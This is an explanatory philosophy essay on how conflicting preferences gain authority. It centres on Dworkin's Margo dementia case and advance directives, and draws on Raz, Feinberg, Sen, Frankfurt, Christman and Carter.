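# What gives one preference authority over another when wishes conflict

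## What does it mean for one preference to have authority over another?

People often want things that cannot both happen, and one person can want incompatible things at different times. Philosophers ask what gives one preference authority over another in these conflicts. A preference has authority over another if it should settle what happens, regardless of how strongly anyone feels it. The problem is pressing in medicine, because patients can leave instructions about their treatment and then, after a stroke or during dementia, come to want something else. Doctors and relatives must then act on one wish and against the other.

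A much-discussed example began with a real patient, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik visited regularly and called Margo. The President's Council on Bioethics quotes his account in *The Limited Wisdom of Advance Directives* (2005). She was cheerful and pleased to see him, though she never knew his name. She enjoyed reading, but her place in the book jumped from day to day. She listened to the same song over and over, apparently without noticing, and always painted the same simple pastel shapes. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known".

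The rest of the case is imaginary. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, while she could still make such decisions, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had Alzheimer's. (In the Council's version, she signs it when she is first diagnosed.) She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors give them to her?

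The two sides of this conflict differ in kind. Before her decline, Margo had a considered wish that doctors withhold treatment. Firlik describes her present pleasures and cheerful temper, but Margo may now have no view about antibiotics at all. She does want things she can have only by staying alive, such as painting and hearing the song, and she has presumably lost her old aversion to living with dementia. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, considers a harsher variant, in which a patient with dementia pleads for the life-prolonging treatment that he once refused. Anyone who thinks that only a wish about the treatment itself can compete with the earlier refusal will see a conflict between two preferences in that patient's case, but between a preference and a benefit in Margo's.

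### Strength and authority

A woman sets her alarm for five so that she can catch an early train. When it rings, she wants to sleep much more than she wanted to catch the train the night before. Few people would conclude from this that she ought to stay in bed, and by noon she probably wouldn't either. Her wish to catch the train has an authority over her wish to sleep that its strength doesn't explain.

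Coming first does not give the earlier wish its authority either. If she had spent the night nursing a sick child and her meeting had been cancelled, the morning wish would deserve to win, again for some reason other than its strength. Strength does count in many choices. If two friends are picking a restaurant and one cares much more, that is a fair reason to go where she likes. But a preference with authority can override a stronger one, so the strength of Margo's evident pleasure in her days does not settle her case, and neither does the strength of whatever horror she felt when she signed.

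A preference may have authority because it is evidence of what is good for the person who has it. People usually know what suits them better than outsiders do, so a doctor who wants to benefit a patient has reason to heed what the patient wants. Dworkin calls this the evidentiary view of why others should respect a person's choices. On this view, a preference loses its authority when the person is a poor judge of the matter. Dworkin infers that the view gives little support for respecting the choices of people with serious dementia. He adds that it gives little support for following their earlier instructions either, because people are poor judges of what would suit them in circumstances they have never experienced.

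Another possibility is that satisfying a preference is itself part of a person's good. On this account, a father who wants his daughter to flourish benefits when she does because he wanted it, not because his wish was a clue to some further benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* holds that, on any reasonable theory of well-being, attaining what one values makes up a large part of one's good. Other parts can outweigh it. The entry gives the example of someone who has never been able to make her own decisions and who cannot see that one thing she values would wreck everything else she values. Whoever decides for her should protect the other values.

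Finally, the holder of the preference may have an entitlement to decide, meaning a right that others follow her choice whether or not it is good. American law generally lets a Jehovah's Witness refuse a life-saving transfusion, and it lets a patient choose death over the amputation of his legs.

Dworkin argues that the evidentiary view cannot explain this right. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, and others let them smoke. A patient may refuse treatment he knows he needs because he believes that other people need it more. Bystanders in these cases are not deferring to a better judge of the chooser's welfare, because they and the chooser agree about it. A defender of the evidentiary view can appeal instead to a general rule, which Dworkin also states, that people do better in the long run if others always let them choose than if others step in whenever they think they see a mistake.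 The smoker is a problem for this rule too, because people's superior knowledge of themselves is a reason to defer to them when they think they are choosing well, but not obviously when they admit that they are not.

### Reasons that replace other reasons

An entitlement also works differently in deliberation, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's terms help describe how. We weigh most reasons against each other, as when a good film is a reason to go out and rain is a reason to stay in. Raz held that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons *not to act on* certain other reasons, however sound those may be. As Moreso explains in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, Raz thought that a legal norm combines an ordinary reason to do what the norm prescribes with an exclusionary reason not to act on the considerations against doing it. In his writing on authority, Raz called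 such a combination pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces some of the reasons that would otherwise bear on the choice.

Raz illustrated this with an arbitrator. Two people who disagree about a debt, say, submit their dispute to her, and she considers the reasons on each side and rules. If the loser refuses to pay because his reasons were better, he has missed the point of going to arbitration. The winner also makes a mistake if she adds the ruling to her original reasons, because the ruling already rests on them and she would be counting them twice. Raz did not confine the idea to law. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) uses it to explain how moral duties differ from ordinary reasons.

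An entitlement to decide has this pre-emptive form. Evidence about a patient's good is instead weighed with all the other reasons, as is the contribution that a satisfied wish makes to her good. When a patient who understands her situation refuses an operation, the benefit *to her* no longer counts as a reason for operating. Other reasons still count, for instance that following someone's will may place too great a burden on third parties.

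Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, draws on Raz to show why the difference matters. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the procedure carries minimal risks and substantial benefits, but he refuses it because he does not think it worth the risk. A doctor might take his refusal very seriously, weigh it against the benefit of the tube, and operate anyway, which is plain paternalism. Now suppose a second doctor weighs the same things, finds that the refusal slightly outweighs the benefit, and leaves Bob alone. She has done what Bob wanted because he wanted it. On Groll's account she may still have failed to respect his will, because she treated it as the weightiest consideration in a decision she took to be hers. Groll calls a will "substantially decisive" when it outweighs the other considerations, and "structurally decisive" when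 it settles the matter because the decision belongs to that person.

Not everyone accepts that exclusion differs from weight. In *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, Emran Mian objects that if "exclusion" means something strong, examples are extremely hard to find, and if it means anything weaker, no one can tell it apart from weight. A critic of this kind would say that Bob's refusal simply has great weight. But that weight would have to behave oddly. His refusal defeats even the saving of his own life, yet if he had a dangerous infection and refused to be alone in a room, a much smaller benefit to the other patients might defeat that refusal. The critic can account for this by giving benefits to Bob almost no weight once he has refused them. But then the weights have the same effect as Raz's exclusion, and the dispute is largely about what to call it.

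The same distinction helps with patients who cannot decide for themselves. At hospital case conferences, Groll heard some clinicians maintain that such a patient's present wishes count for nothing as wishes. Others spoke as though respecting the patient's will remained central, as it ordinarily is. He thinks both are wrong, because the wishes count but only as considerations to weigh. One mundane reason to weigh them, Dworkin notes, is that opposing a patient may agitate him so much that it does more harm than good. Groll explicitly leaves aside what to do when a patient's present wishes conflict with those he expressed before his decline.

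Margo's case is such a conflict, and how it should be resolved depends largely on where her earlier wish gets its authority. If her refusal was evidence of what would be good for her, her doctors now have more recent evidence. If satisfying the refusal is part of her good, they must weigh it against the months or years of contentment that antibiotics might bring. But if she was entitled to decide, and that entitlement still applies, her doctors may not treat her for the sake of her contentment, however great it is.

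### Between people, within a person, across time

Whether an entitlement can settle a conflict depends on whose preferences conflict. When two people want different things, we can ask who is entitled to decide. Because it is Bob's body, his doctor's opinion about the tube, however well founded, does not entitle her to a say in the decision.

Asking who has the right to decide doesn't resolve the conflict for a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop wanting one. Both wishes are hers, she has them at the same moment, and she has the right to act on either. Other people can fully respect that right and still not know which wish should count as what she really wants.

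Conflicts across time share something with each of these. The woman with the alarm clock is one person, like the smoker, but she holds her conflicting wishes at different times, and she tries to control in advance what she will do when she holds the later one. Unlike Margo, she can also reconsider in the morning with her faculties intact. Some philosophers doubt that Margo is even the same person as the woman who signed, in which case her conflict would be between two people. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, usefully separates that doubt from what he calls the "problem of normative authority", since even someone convinced that Margo is the same person must still explain why her former self may decide for her present one.

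### The orthodox ranking

Medical ethics and law have a standard approach to patients who cannot decide for themselves, with its own terms. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision. A patient can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. In Dworkin's example, a patient who can no longer run complicated business affairs may still be able to judge whether to stay at home or enter an institution. An *advance directive* is a set of instructions a person gives, while she has capacity, about her treatment if she loses it. Some directives specify treatments or guiding values (people often call the written kind living wills), and others only name the person who should decide. A *surrogate* is the person who decides for the patient, whether chosen by the patient, the family or the law.

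A surrogate can decide for a patient in two ways. Under *substituted judgement*, she tries to decide as the patient would have if able, using what she knows of the patient's values, habits and past choices. Under the *best interests standard*, she decides by what is good for the patient. Courts have tended to interpret this standard generically, asking what a reasonable person would want and considering comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of function. The Stanford entry points out that the standard need not be read so impersonally, since what is best for someone may depend heavily on what that person cares about.

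The orthodox view puts these in order:

1. Follow the patient's directive, if she left one that covers the situation.
2. Without a directive, use substituted judgement.
3. If too little is known about the patient's values for that, or if she never had the capacity to decide, use the best interests standard.

The argument for the order starts from patients like Bob. According to this argument, if doctors must follow a capable patient's choice even against her own good, they should not stop merely because she can no longer repeat it, and a directive or a careful reconstruction is the closest remaining thing to her choice. Dworkin accepts this argument for directives but not for reconstructions. He thinks a right to decide can attach to a directive because it records an actual decision by the patient. A reconstruction records only the surrogate's decision, so he treats it only as evidence of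 the patient's interests. If he is right, the second step of the order, reconstruction, belongs with the third, and the authority of the patient's own choice supports only the first.

American courts developed the order largely in cases about patients who were permanently unconscious. Karen Ann Quinlan was a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family wanted to remove her respirator. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware that she would soon return to the same condition, and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the machine. It let her family make that choice using their best judgement of what she would have wanted. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled in the case of Nancy Cruzan, another young woman in a vegetative state, that states could require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's earlier wishes before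 anyone withdrew treatment. Both cases were about how to establish what the patient had wanted or would have wanted. Neither woman had any present wish or enjoyment that could conflict with that. An interest simply in being alive, which the President's Council suggests a living person has, would not be a competing preference.

Courts have had more difficulty with conscious patients. *In re Conroy*, which the New Jersey court decided nine years after *Quinlan*, concerned an elderly nursing-home resident with severe dementia who was awake and had about a year to live. Her nephew asked to have her feeding tube removed, arguing that she had shunned doctors all her life. The court would have followed clear evidence that she would have refused the tube, but it found none. If there was only some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, the court permitted withdrawal only if the burdens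 of her continued life with the treatment clearly outweighed the benefits. If there was no such evidence, it also required that her pain be so severe and unavoidable that treating her would be inhumane. Several other state supreme courts have since refused to end the treatment of conscious patients on the basis of informal past remarks.

These rulings allowed the patient's present condition to count again, but only where her earlier wishes were unclear. Margo's earlier wishes are clear, so the ranking settles her case at its first step, as Dworkin thought it should, before her contentment can count.

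The *Quinlan* court's thought experiment does not help either. Suppose Margo became lucid for an hour, knowing that she would then slip back. The values that led her to sign would presumably return with her ability to reason, and she would refuse the antibiotics again. Unlike Quinlan, though, Margo already has an outlook, and restoring her ability to choose would also replace it. The woman with that outlook, who likes her song and her pastel shapes, is the one who has pneumonia.

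## When two people want different things, whose preference decides?

The economist Amartya Sen holds in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that if a man wants pink walls in his living room, society should let him have them, even if most of his neighbours would rather see them white. Sen also thinks people should be free to sleep on their backs or their bellies, whatever their neighbours prefer.

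There are two ways to conclude that a man may paint his walls pink when his neighbours object. One is to weigh everyone's preferences by strength and find that he cares about his walls more than all his neighbours combined. The other is to say that the walls are his, so only his preference counts. The two methods give different answers once the neighbours care enough in total. If pink slightly pains each of four hundred neighbours, their combined preferences may outweigh his under the first method.

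### Weighing every preference

Utilitarians who measure welfare by the satisfaction of preferences add up everyone's preferences and choose the outcome with the greatest total satisfaction. The appeal of this method is that nobody's wish counts for more because of who holds it. Bernard Williams objected with the case of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If the majority is large enough and its prejudice severe enough, the sum may favour removing the minority.

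R. M. Hare, a leading utilitarian, accepted that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, the Nazi ought to get his way. But Hare said that no actual Nazi had desires that intense. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that large numbers can make up for a lack of intensity. Suppose each of *n* bigots would gain *g* from an expulsion and each of *m* victims would lose *L*. Expulsion produces a net gain whenever *n* × *g* is greater than *m* × *L*, or equivalently when *n*/*m* is greater than *L*/*g*. So even if each victim loses a thousand times what each bigot gains, there is a net gain if there are more than a thousand bigots per victim.

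Hare also argued that we learn our moral intuitions for everyday use, so they are poor guides to fantastic cases. Chang answers that this shows only that our intuitions about the bigots might be wrong. Milder cases also arise in ordinary politics. A government might find the benefits and drawbacks of restricting immigration almost evenly balanced until it counts the satisfaction that restriction would give xenophobes.

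Chang sets out a comparison from Sen in which a poor man gains some satisfaction and a richer man loses some. In one version, a tax moves money from the richer man to the poorer. In the other, the poor man tortures the richer man and enjoys it. If the gains and losses are the same size in both versions, anyone who looks only at their size must rate the two outcomes equally.

### A domain of one's own

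John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the second method in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that others may use force against a person only to prevent harm to someone else, and that in what merely concerns himself "his independence is, of right, absolute". One of Mill's arguments is that people know themselves better than others do. Another, which Feinberg (1983) calls the "moral muscles argument" in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, is that a person's highest good lies in developing powers such as judgement and moral preference. Like muscles, these grow only with use, so people must be free to make even foolish choices.

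Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, points out that neither argument supports an absolute right. Interference always harms a person in some way, but Mill could not show that this harm is always greater than the harm that interference prevents. If the right exists only because it serves the person's good, it doesn't apply in the rare cases where it clearly fails to do so, and Mill made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery.

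Feinberg prefers a right that does not derive from the person's good and that prevails when the two conflict. If someone rashly risks his life, it "is after all his life; it belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg models this right on the sovereignty of nations. A person alone decides what happens to her body, so long as she is capable of deciding. No one may operate on her without her consent, and if she consents and a surgeon is willing, no one may forbid it. Her domain also includes her privacy, her property and at least the major decisions of her life, such as whether to marry, which career to enter and whether to have children.

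Sovereignty of this kind does not come in degrees. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, though the jets are a more serious matter. Feinberg therefore advises liberals who can accept seat-belt laws to draw the boundary of personal sovereignty so that seat belts fall outside it, rather than call the laws small infringements that safety outweighs. Inside the boundary, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes the position, a benefit that someone would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

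The boundary of a person's domain is hard to draw. Feinberg follows Mill and includes the decisions that directly and chiefly affect only the person who makes them. He imagines a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and rises fresh for work. The drinking saddens the colleagues who like him and sets a bad example to anyone who knows, but Feinberg thinks these effects are too remote to count. The neighbours' distress at the pink walls, however, is not remote. To keep the walls in the man's domain, a defender of sovereignty has to explain why some of what other people feel about his choices doesn't count.

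### Discounting some preferences

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, because counting external ones is a form of double counting.

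Suppose Ann and Ben want the same flat equally strongly, and Ben's friend Carl wants Ben to have it. If we count Carl's preference, Ben gets the flat because someone likes him. Ann's chances then depend on how much other people like her, as well as on how many of them want the flat. Dworkin thought this corrupted the equality that made weighing preferences attractive.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered the charge of double counting by arguing that Carl has a wish too, and that ignoring it undercounts him. Chang agrees that the charge assumes what it should prove, and Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so he must think the Nazi profoundly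 wrong. Dworkin concluded that the utilitarian cannot consistently be neutral about whether the Nazi gets what he wants. Chang sees no contradiction, since one can think a theory false, campaign against it and still count the disappointment of those who believe it. But he finds the position awkward, because this utilitarian would sacrifice some people's own interests to satisfy preferences that rest on theories the utilitarian considers baseless.

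Dworkin's exclusion also covers generous preferences. An ascetic may want less for himself so that others can have more, and Dworkin held that this wish depends on an external preference and should not count. A planner who took this literally would have a reason to give the ascetic more than he wants. Chang proposes instead to ignore people's preferences about how others should live, but to respect whatever motives, including moral ones, guide how they run their own lives.

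The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi at first drew the line more narrowly. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" but kept ordinary partiality towards family and friends. He thought that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. In his view, a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality.

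J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, thought that no pleasure was bad in itself. He said we recoil from sadists because they invariably do harm, which the calculation already includes. On this view, the bigots' pleasure still counts in the total. A different difficulty for Harsanyi's view is how to tell which preferences are antisocial. He mentions an earlier proposal to disregard all "illegitimate" interests, and admits that it gave no clear criterion for identifying them. His own list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, but a tenant who resents the landlord who cheated her, and wants him to lose by it, may only want justice. Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's broader exclusion of all external preferences.

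### Two readers and one book

Giving people domains can clash with a principle that few people dispute. The *Pareto principle*, in its weak form, holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome for society. Sen showed the conflict with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude may read it, Lewd may read it, or nobody may. They rank these outcomes as follows:

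| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather endure reading the book himself than think of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's shock at reading it even more. Suppose each has the right to decide whether he reads the book.

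1. If Lewd isn't reading it, the choice between Prude reading it and nobody reading it belongs to Prude. He prefers nobody, so it is better that nobody reads it than that Prude does.
2. If Prude isn't reading it, the choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it belongs to Lewd. He prefers to read, so it is better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does.

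So Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading. Every outcome is worse than one of the others, so society has no best choice.

The cycle arises because each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own. Sen and Williams observe of a similar pair that a person's stronger desire need not be the morally more important one. If we ignore external preferences, as Dworkin recommends, the cycle disappears and Lewd gets the book. But both men would rather Prude had it, so this overrides a unanimous preference. Sen accepts this, concluding that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way when the preferences behind it are meddlesome.

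Allan Gibbard keeps the principle but lets people waive their rights. Prude gains little by leaving the book alone, because Lewd will then read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude would do better to promise to read it if Lewd promises not to, and Lewd would welcome the bargain. Gibbard therefore gives up the idea that a personal right always protects a personal matter from meddling. Sen complained that whenever the principle and a personal right conflict in Gibbard's scheme, the right gives way. Chang answers that it gives way only when its holder judges that he cares more about something else.

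Sen also doubted that the bargain would come about. Lewd cannot make sure Prude reads the book, and either man might refuse because he thinks people should mind their own business. Chang regards the first problem as merely practical. He says a man who refuses on principle does not, all things considered, prefer the trade, so there is no unanimous preference to override.

Robert Nozick took rights out of the social ranking. In his account, people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and a social ranking may guide only the choices that remain. Lewd therefore reads the book and Prude doesn't, unless they strike a bargain. This means that even a unanimous preference has no authority over matters that rights cover. If Prude and Lewd fail to agree because neither trusts the other, they end up with an outcome they both like less, and nobody may impose the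 one they both prefer.

Under either reply, the intensity of Prude's horror at Lewd reading the book does not settle anything. Prude can keep Lewd from reading it only by offering something Lewd wants more.

### The wishes of the dead

Lewd can complain if someone takes his book away, but the dead never learn what becomes of their wishes. Suppose a man asked to be buried beside his parents, but his widow wants to keep his ashes near her. Or suppose a woman refused to donate her organs, and a patient will die without a liver transplant. The dead have no feelings, so if only present feelings count, the living win both disputes.

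Thomas Nagel argued that a person can suffer a misfortune without experiencing it, and that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way round. Feinberg similarly thought that slander spread among people whose good opinion a man values harms him even if he never hears of it. He also claimed, in a passage that *The interests of the dead* quotes, that some of a person's interests survive his death, as the debts and claims of his estate do. A *surviving interest* is one that others can still satisfy or set back after its holder dies.

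Ernest Partridge objected that an interest needs someone to hold it. The betrayed man doesn't know about the betrayal, but he still exists, while a dead person does not. Partridge said that if we talk of duties to the dead, we commit ourselves to the absurd judgement "We owe X to P, and there is no ...". Joan Callahan also denied that the dead have interests.

Feinberg came to think that the harm falls on the person as he was when alive. Suppose a woman spends thirty years building a school, and it closes the year after her death. The closure makes it true that she spent those years on something that would not last, though it has no effect on the past. Steven Luper likewise argues that some events after people die are good or bad for them. Hedonists, who think that only the quality of our experiences makes our lives go well or badly, must disagree. As *Posthumous Harm* points out, they can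 still hold that death itself is bad for someone who would otherwise have had a better life.

People who side with Partridge and Callahan can still defend honouring the wishes of the dead as a practice. Living people want to know that others will carry out their instructions, and they save and give accordingly. Harsanyi's argument about promises extends to wills. Someone who judges promises one at a time will break a promise whenever breaking it does slightly more good. But if everyone knew that people did this, nobody could rely on a promise, and people would do less for one another in exchange for promises. A general habit of ignoring wills would have a similar effect.

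The two defences give different answers when ignoring a dead man's wish would leave no living person worse off. Suppose the man told only his brother that he wanted to be buried beside his parents, and the brother promised to see to it. If the brother now keeps quiet and lets the widow have the ashes, he does not weaken anyone's confidence in such promises. Feinberg can say that the brother has still set back one of the dead man's interests. A defender of the practice must either argue that its rules apply even when no one would know they had been broken, or accept that the brother may give the widow the ashes.

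The defences also differ over reform. A government might announce that from next year surgeons may take organs from anyone who dies. This plan would break no one's trust, so a defender of the practice could object mainly on behalf of living people who were distressed by it. But if people's interest in what happens to their bodies survives their death, that interest would count against the plan however well the government publicised it.

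The dead woman's surviving interest in keeping her liver still has to be weighed against another patient's interest in staying alive, and it is hard to see how it could outweigh that. Anyone who thinks her refusal settles the matter anyway must believe that her right to decide survives her death. Feinberg's formula gives her authority over her body only while she can decide. To extend it past her death, one would have to say that what matters is that she decided while she could, which is also how Dworkin defends advance directives.

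### Two distinct individuals

Personal sovereignty does not extend to other people, so no one has authority over how another person lives merely because his preference is stronger, better considered or older. A father may have thought about his daughter's career for twenty years and she for a week, but the choice is still hers. Feinberg's analogy between personal and national sovereignty fails on this point, because the members of a nation have rights of their own and a person's limbs do not. A person may choose to have a limb removed, but when a state sets out to exterminate part of its population, other states may intervene.

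If Margo and the woman who signed the directive are two different people, the refusal of antibiotics is one person's preference about whether another should live. It has no more authority than the father's preference, unless the signer kept some right over the body Margo now occupies. Margo may not be capable of deciding either, in which case someone else must decide for her. But if Margo is the woman who signed, both wishes concern her own body and life, so her doctors can't use rules for dividing authority between people to choose which wish to follow.

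## Which of a person's conflicting wishes speaks for that person?

If a smoker craves cigarettes but also wants to stop craving them, many people would say that the wish to stop is the one that is really hers. Several philosophers have tried to explain what makes a wish someone's own. If one of them is right, Margo's doctors might be able to settle her case by asking which wish is really hers.

### Wanting to want

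Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He called a desire to do or have something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but not want the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt was more interested in people who do want a particular first-order desire to move them to act. He called this kind of second-order desire a *second-order volition*.

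Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants the desire to stay off it to win, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When the craving wins, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The desire to abstain speaks for him although it is weaker. A second addict has the same desires but does not care which wins. Frankfurt called him a *wanton*, his term for any creature without second-order volitions, including animals and very young children. Neither of the wanton's desires speaks for him, because he takes no side between them.

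Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a second-order volition should have this authority. He pointed out that it is only another desire, so including it in a conflict adds a contender without showing which should win. Suppose the addict wants his wish to abstain to win only because he fears his neighbours' contempt, and he also wishes he cared less about his neighbours. This third-order desire opposes his second-order one, and he could have a fourth-order desire about that. There seems to be no reason to stop at any one level.

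Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check, and so on for ever, but she can sensibly stop when she is confident that further checking would give the same answer. Frankfurt thought a person can likewise stop at a desire when he is wholehearted about it, meaning that he has no unresolved conflict over it and expects further reflection to reveal none. Frankfurt later described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with the desire, that is, having no inclination to change it.

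This stops the regress, but people can have bad reasons for lacking any inclination to change. A depressed man may stop resisting a habit he used to hate simply because he is too tired. Frankfurt required that the satisfaction come from the person's understanding of his own state of mind. This requirement may exclude the depressed man, and it probably excludes Margo as well. She shows no wish to be different, but nothing in Firlik's account suggests that she has considered the matter.

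### Values and policies

Watson thought the important difference was between desiring something and valuing it. A mother bathing a screaming child may have a sudden urge to drown it, yet see no reason to do so, not even one that other reasons outweigh. In Watson's view, her values speak for her, meaning her considered judgements about what is worth doing. These are judgements about how to act rather than desires about her desires, so he did not need to appeal to higher and higher levels of desire to find one with authority.

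However, people do not always stand behind their own judgements. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in a runaway slave, because everyone he knows has taught him so, but he finds he can't do it. On Watson's original view, Huck's belief speaks for him and his sympathy, like the mother's urge, does not. Most readers think better of his sympathy. Watson later conceded that a person may fully embrace a course of action that he does not judge to be best.

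Michael Bratman looked instead to people's plans, and in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) he gave a central place to policies about which desires to treat as reasons. A man with a bad temper might have a policy of never treating his anger as a reason to send a message the same day. However strong his anger is, he doesn't count it when he decides whether to send one. Bratman thought such policies speak for a person because they organise his life over time, connecting what he intended last year with what he does today. Policies can also settle questions that value judgements leave open. A woman who thinks medicine and music equally worthwhile may decide to organise her life around music, and her policy then speaks for her even though she doesn't judge music to be better.

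Margo's directive resembles a policy of this kind, because she signed it to control how her life would go later. But a policy normally organises a life because the person remembers it and acts on it, and Margo can no longer do either. On one reading, her doctors carry out the policy for her. On another, the policy lapsed when she became unable to follow it. Bratman designed his account for people who can still govern themselves, and it seems compatible with both readings.

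### Wishes that other people have shaped

Suppose a sect leader spends years training a recruit to obey him. The recruit comes to want to obey and wants that desire to govern him. He judges obedience to be the best way to live, plans his days around it, and has no doubts. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would all have to count his wish to obey as the one that speaks for him, unless they added a condition about how he acquired it. Frankfurt declined to add one because he thought that a wish's authority depends on the person's attitude toward it, however he came to have that attitude.

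Oppression can have the same effect without any single manipulator. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a wife who always defers to her husband because she believes this is a woman's proper role. She may be wholehearted, and she isn't fighting any craving. Disregarding every value that other people instilled in her would be too simple, because all of us get most of our values, including the good ones, from parents and neighbours.

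In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman develops a test of *non-alienation*. A wish or value is authentically someone's own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on it in various circumstances and in light of how she came to have it. Alienation requires wanting to repudiate the wish, not just mildly regretting it. She need not have chosen the value or actually carry out the reflection. If the recruit would be appalled to learn how the leader had trained him, his wish to obey fails the test.

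A thorough enough leader would also have trained the recruit to approve of the training. Christman therefore requires that the person be able to "reflect adequately without constriction, pathology, or manipulation". The wife in Hill's example is harder to classify. If she learned exactly how her upbringing had formed her and still felt no alienation, she would pass Christman's test. Natalie Stoljar argues against accounts of this kind, claiming that preferences based on oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, however the woman reflects on them.

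### Margo's settled disposition

Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, applies Christman's test to Margo and concludes that her doctors should give her the antibiotics. Carter proposes that anyone deciding for a patient should follow a single principle, determining authenticity, instead of choosing between respect for autonomy and the patient's good. The decision-maker uses the patient's present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions to work out what she would authentically prefer.

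Margo cannot reflect in the way the test involves, and Carter doubts that Christman meant it for patients like her. But Carter argues that if the reflection need not actually take place, someone else can do it on the patient's behalf. Patients with impaired capacity often keep stable preferences, and Margo does the same things every day with the same contentment. The decision-maker can ask whether Margo would feel alienated from these preferences if she could reflect on them.

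The answer depends on which Margo we imagine reflecting. The woman who signed the directive would certainly reject her present life. Carter sets her verdict aside because she did not know what living with dementia would be like and because dementia changes how people see themselves. Carter thinks the Margo who matters is the present one, if she were able to reflect. Since this Margo is evidently happy, she would be far more likely to feel alienated from the directive than from her wish to go on living.

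Carter argues that people often outgrow the stories of their lives. This is her reply to someone who might object that the directive fits Margo's story and her present contentment does not. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain her life would be incomplete without a musical career, but she later gave up the idea without betraying herself. A white supremacist who abandons his views after seeing the evidence also breaks with his past and loses nothing of value by it.

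Carter thinks an earlier wish can sometimes override a present one. An alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it, whatever he says later. When he begs for it, his craving is probably not authentic, because he will repudiate it once it passes. Carter treats Dworkin's example of a delirious Jehovah's Witness the same way. The man begs for a transfusion but would be horrified by it on recovering, so his plea does not express what he authentically wants, though it might if he had already been questioning his faith. Margo's dementia, by contrast, will never pass, and Carter sees little point in asking what Margo would think without it.

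This argument relies heavily on permanence. Suppose the sect leader's training is irreversible. If we should ignore how people would feel in circumstances that can never arise, the recruit's obedience counts as authentic under Christman's test because the training was so thorough. Carter could answer that the test rules out reflection distorted by manipulation, but Christman also ruled out pathology, which includes dementia.

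Carter considers a related objection, that Margo might start to worry about the shape of her life if she regained the power to reflect. Carter grants that this is conceivable, but thinks the decision-maker should disregard the worry unless the present Margo shows some sign of it, since Margo will never actually have it. Yet Margo's inability to reflect is as permanent as the rest of her condition. Carter removes that one effect of the dementia in her test and keeps the others, and a defender of the directive can fairly ask why she treats that effect differently.

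Carter limits her conclusion to simple cases, in which the treatment is harmless and the patient refused it only because she did not want to live with dementia. Suppose Margo had also signed an order against resuscitation, partly to avoid a longer life with dementia and partly because resuscitation can break a frail person's ribs and seldom works. The first reason may no longer express what Margo wants. But nothing suggests that she has stopped minding pain, so Carter would follow the order. Carter would also follow a refusal of a treatment that was likely to cause incontinence, unless the patient had since been incontinent and had not seemed bothered. She therefore wants people to record why they refuse a treatment as well as what they refuse.

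The principle rests on a view of freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. Margo depends on other people to decide for her, so on this view they dominate her unless their decisions follow her own interpretation of her interests. Carter (2025), in *Determining the Authentic Interests of People Living with Dementia*, keeps the principle and draws attention to the power and social status of the people involved.

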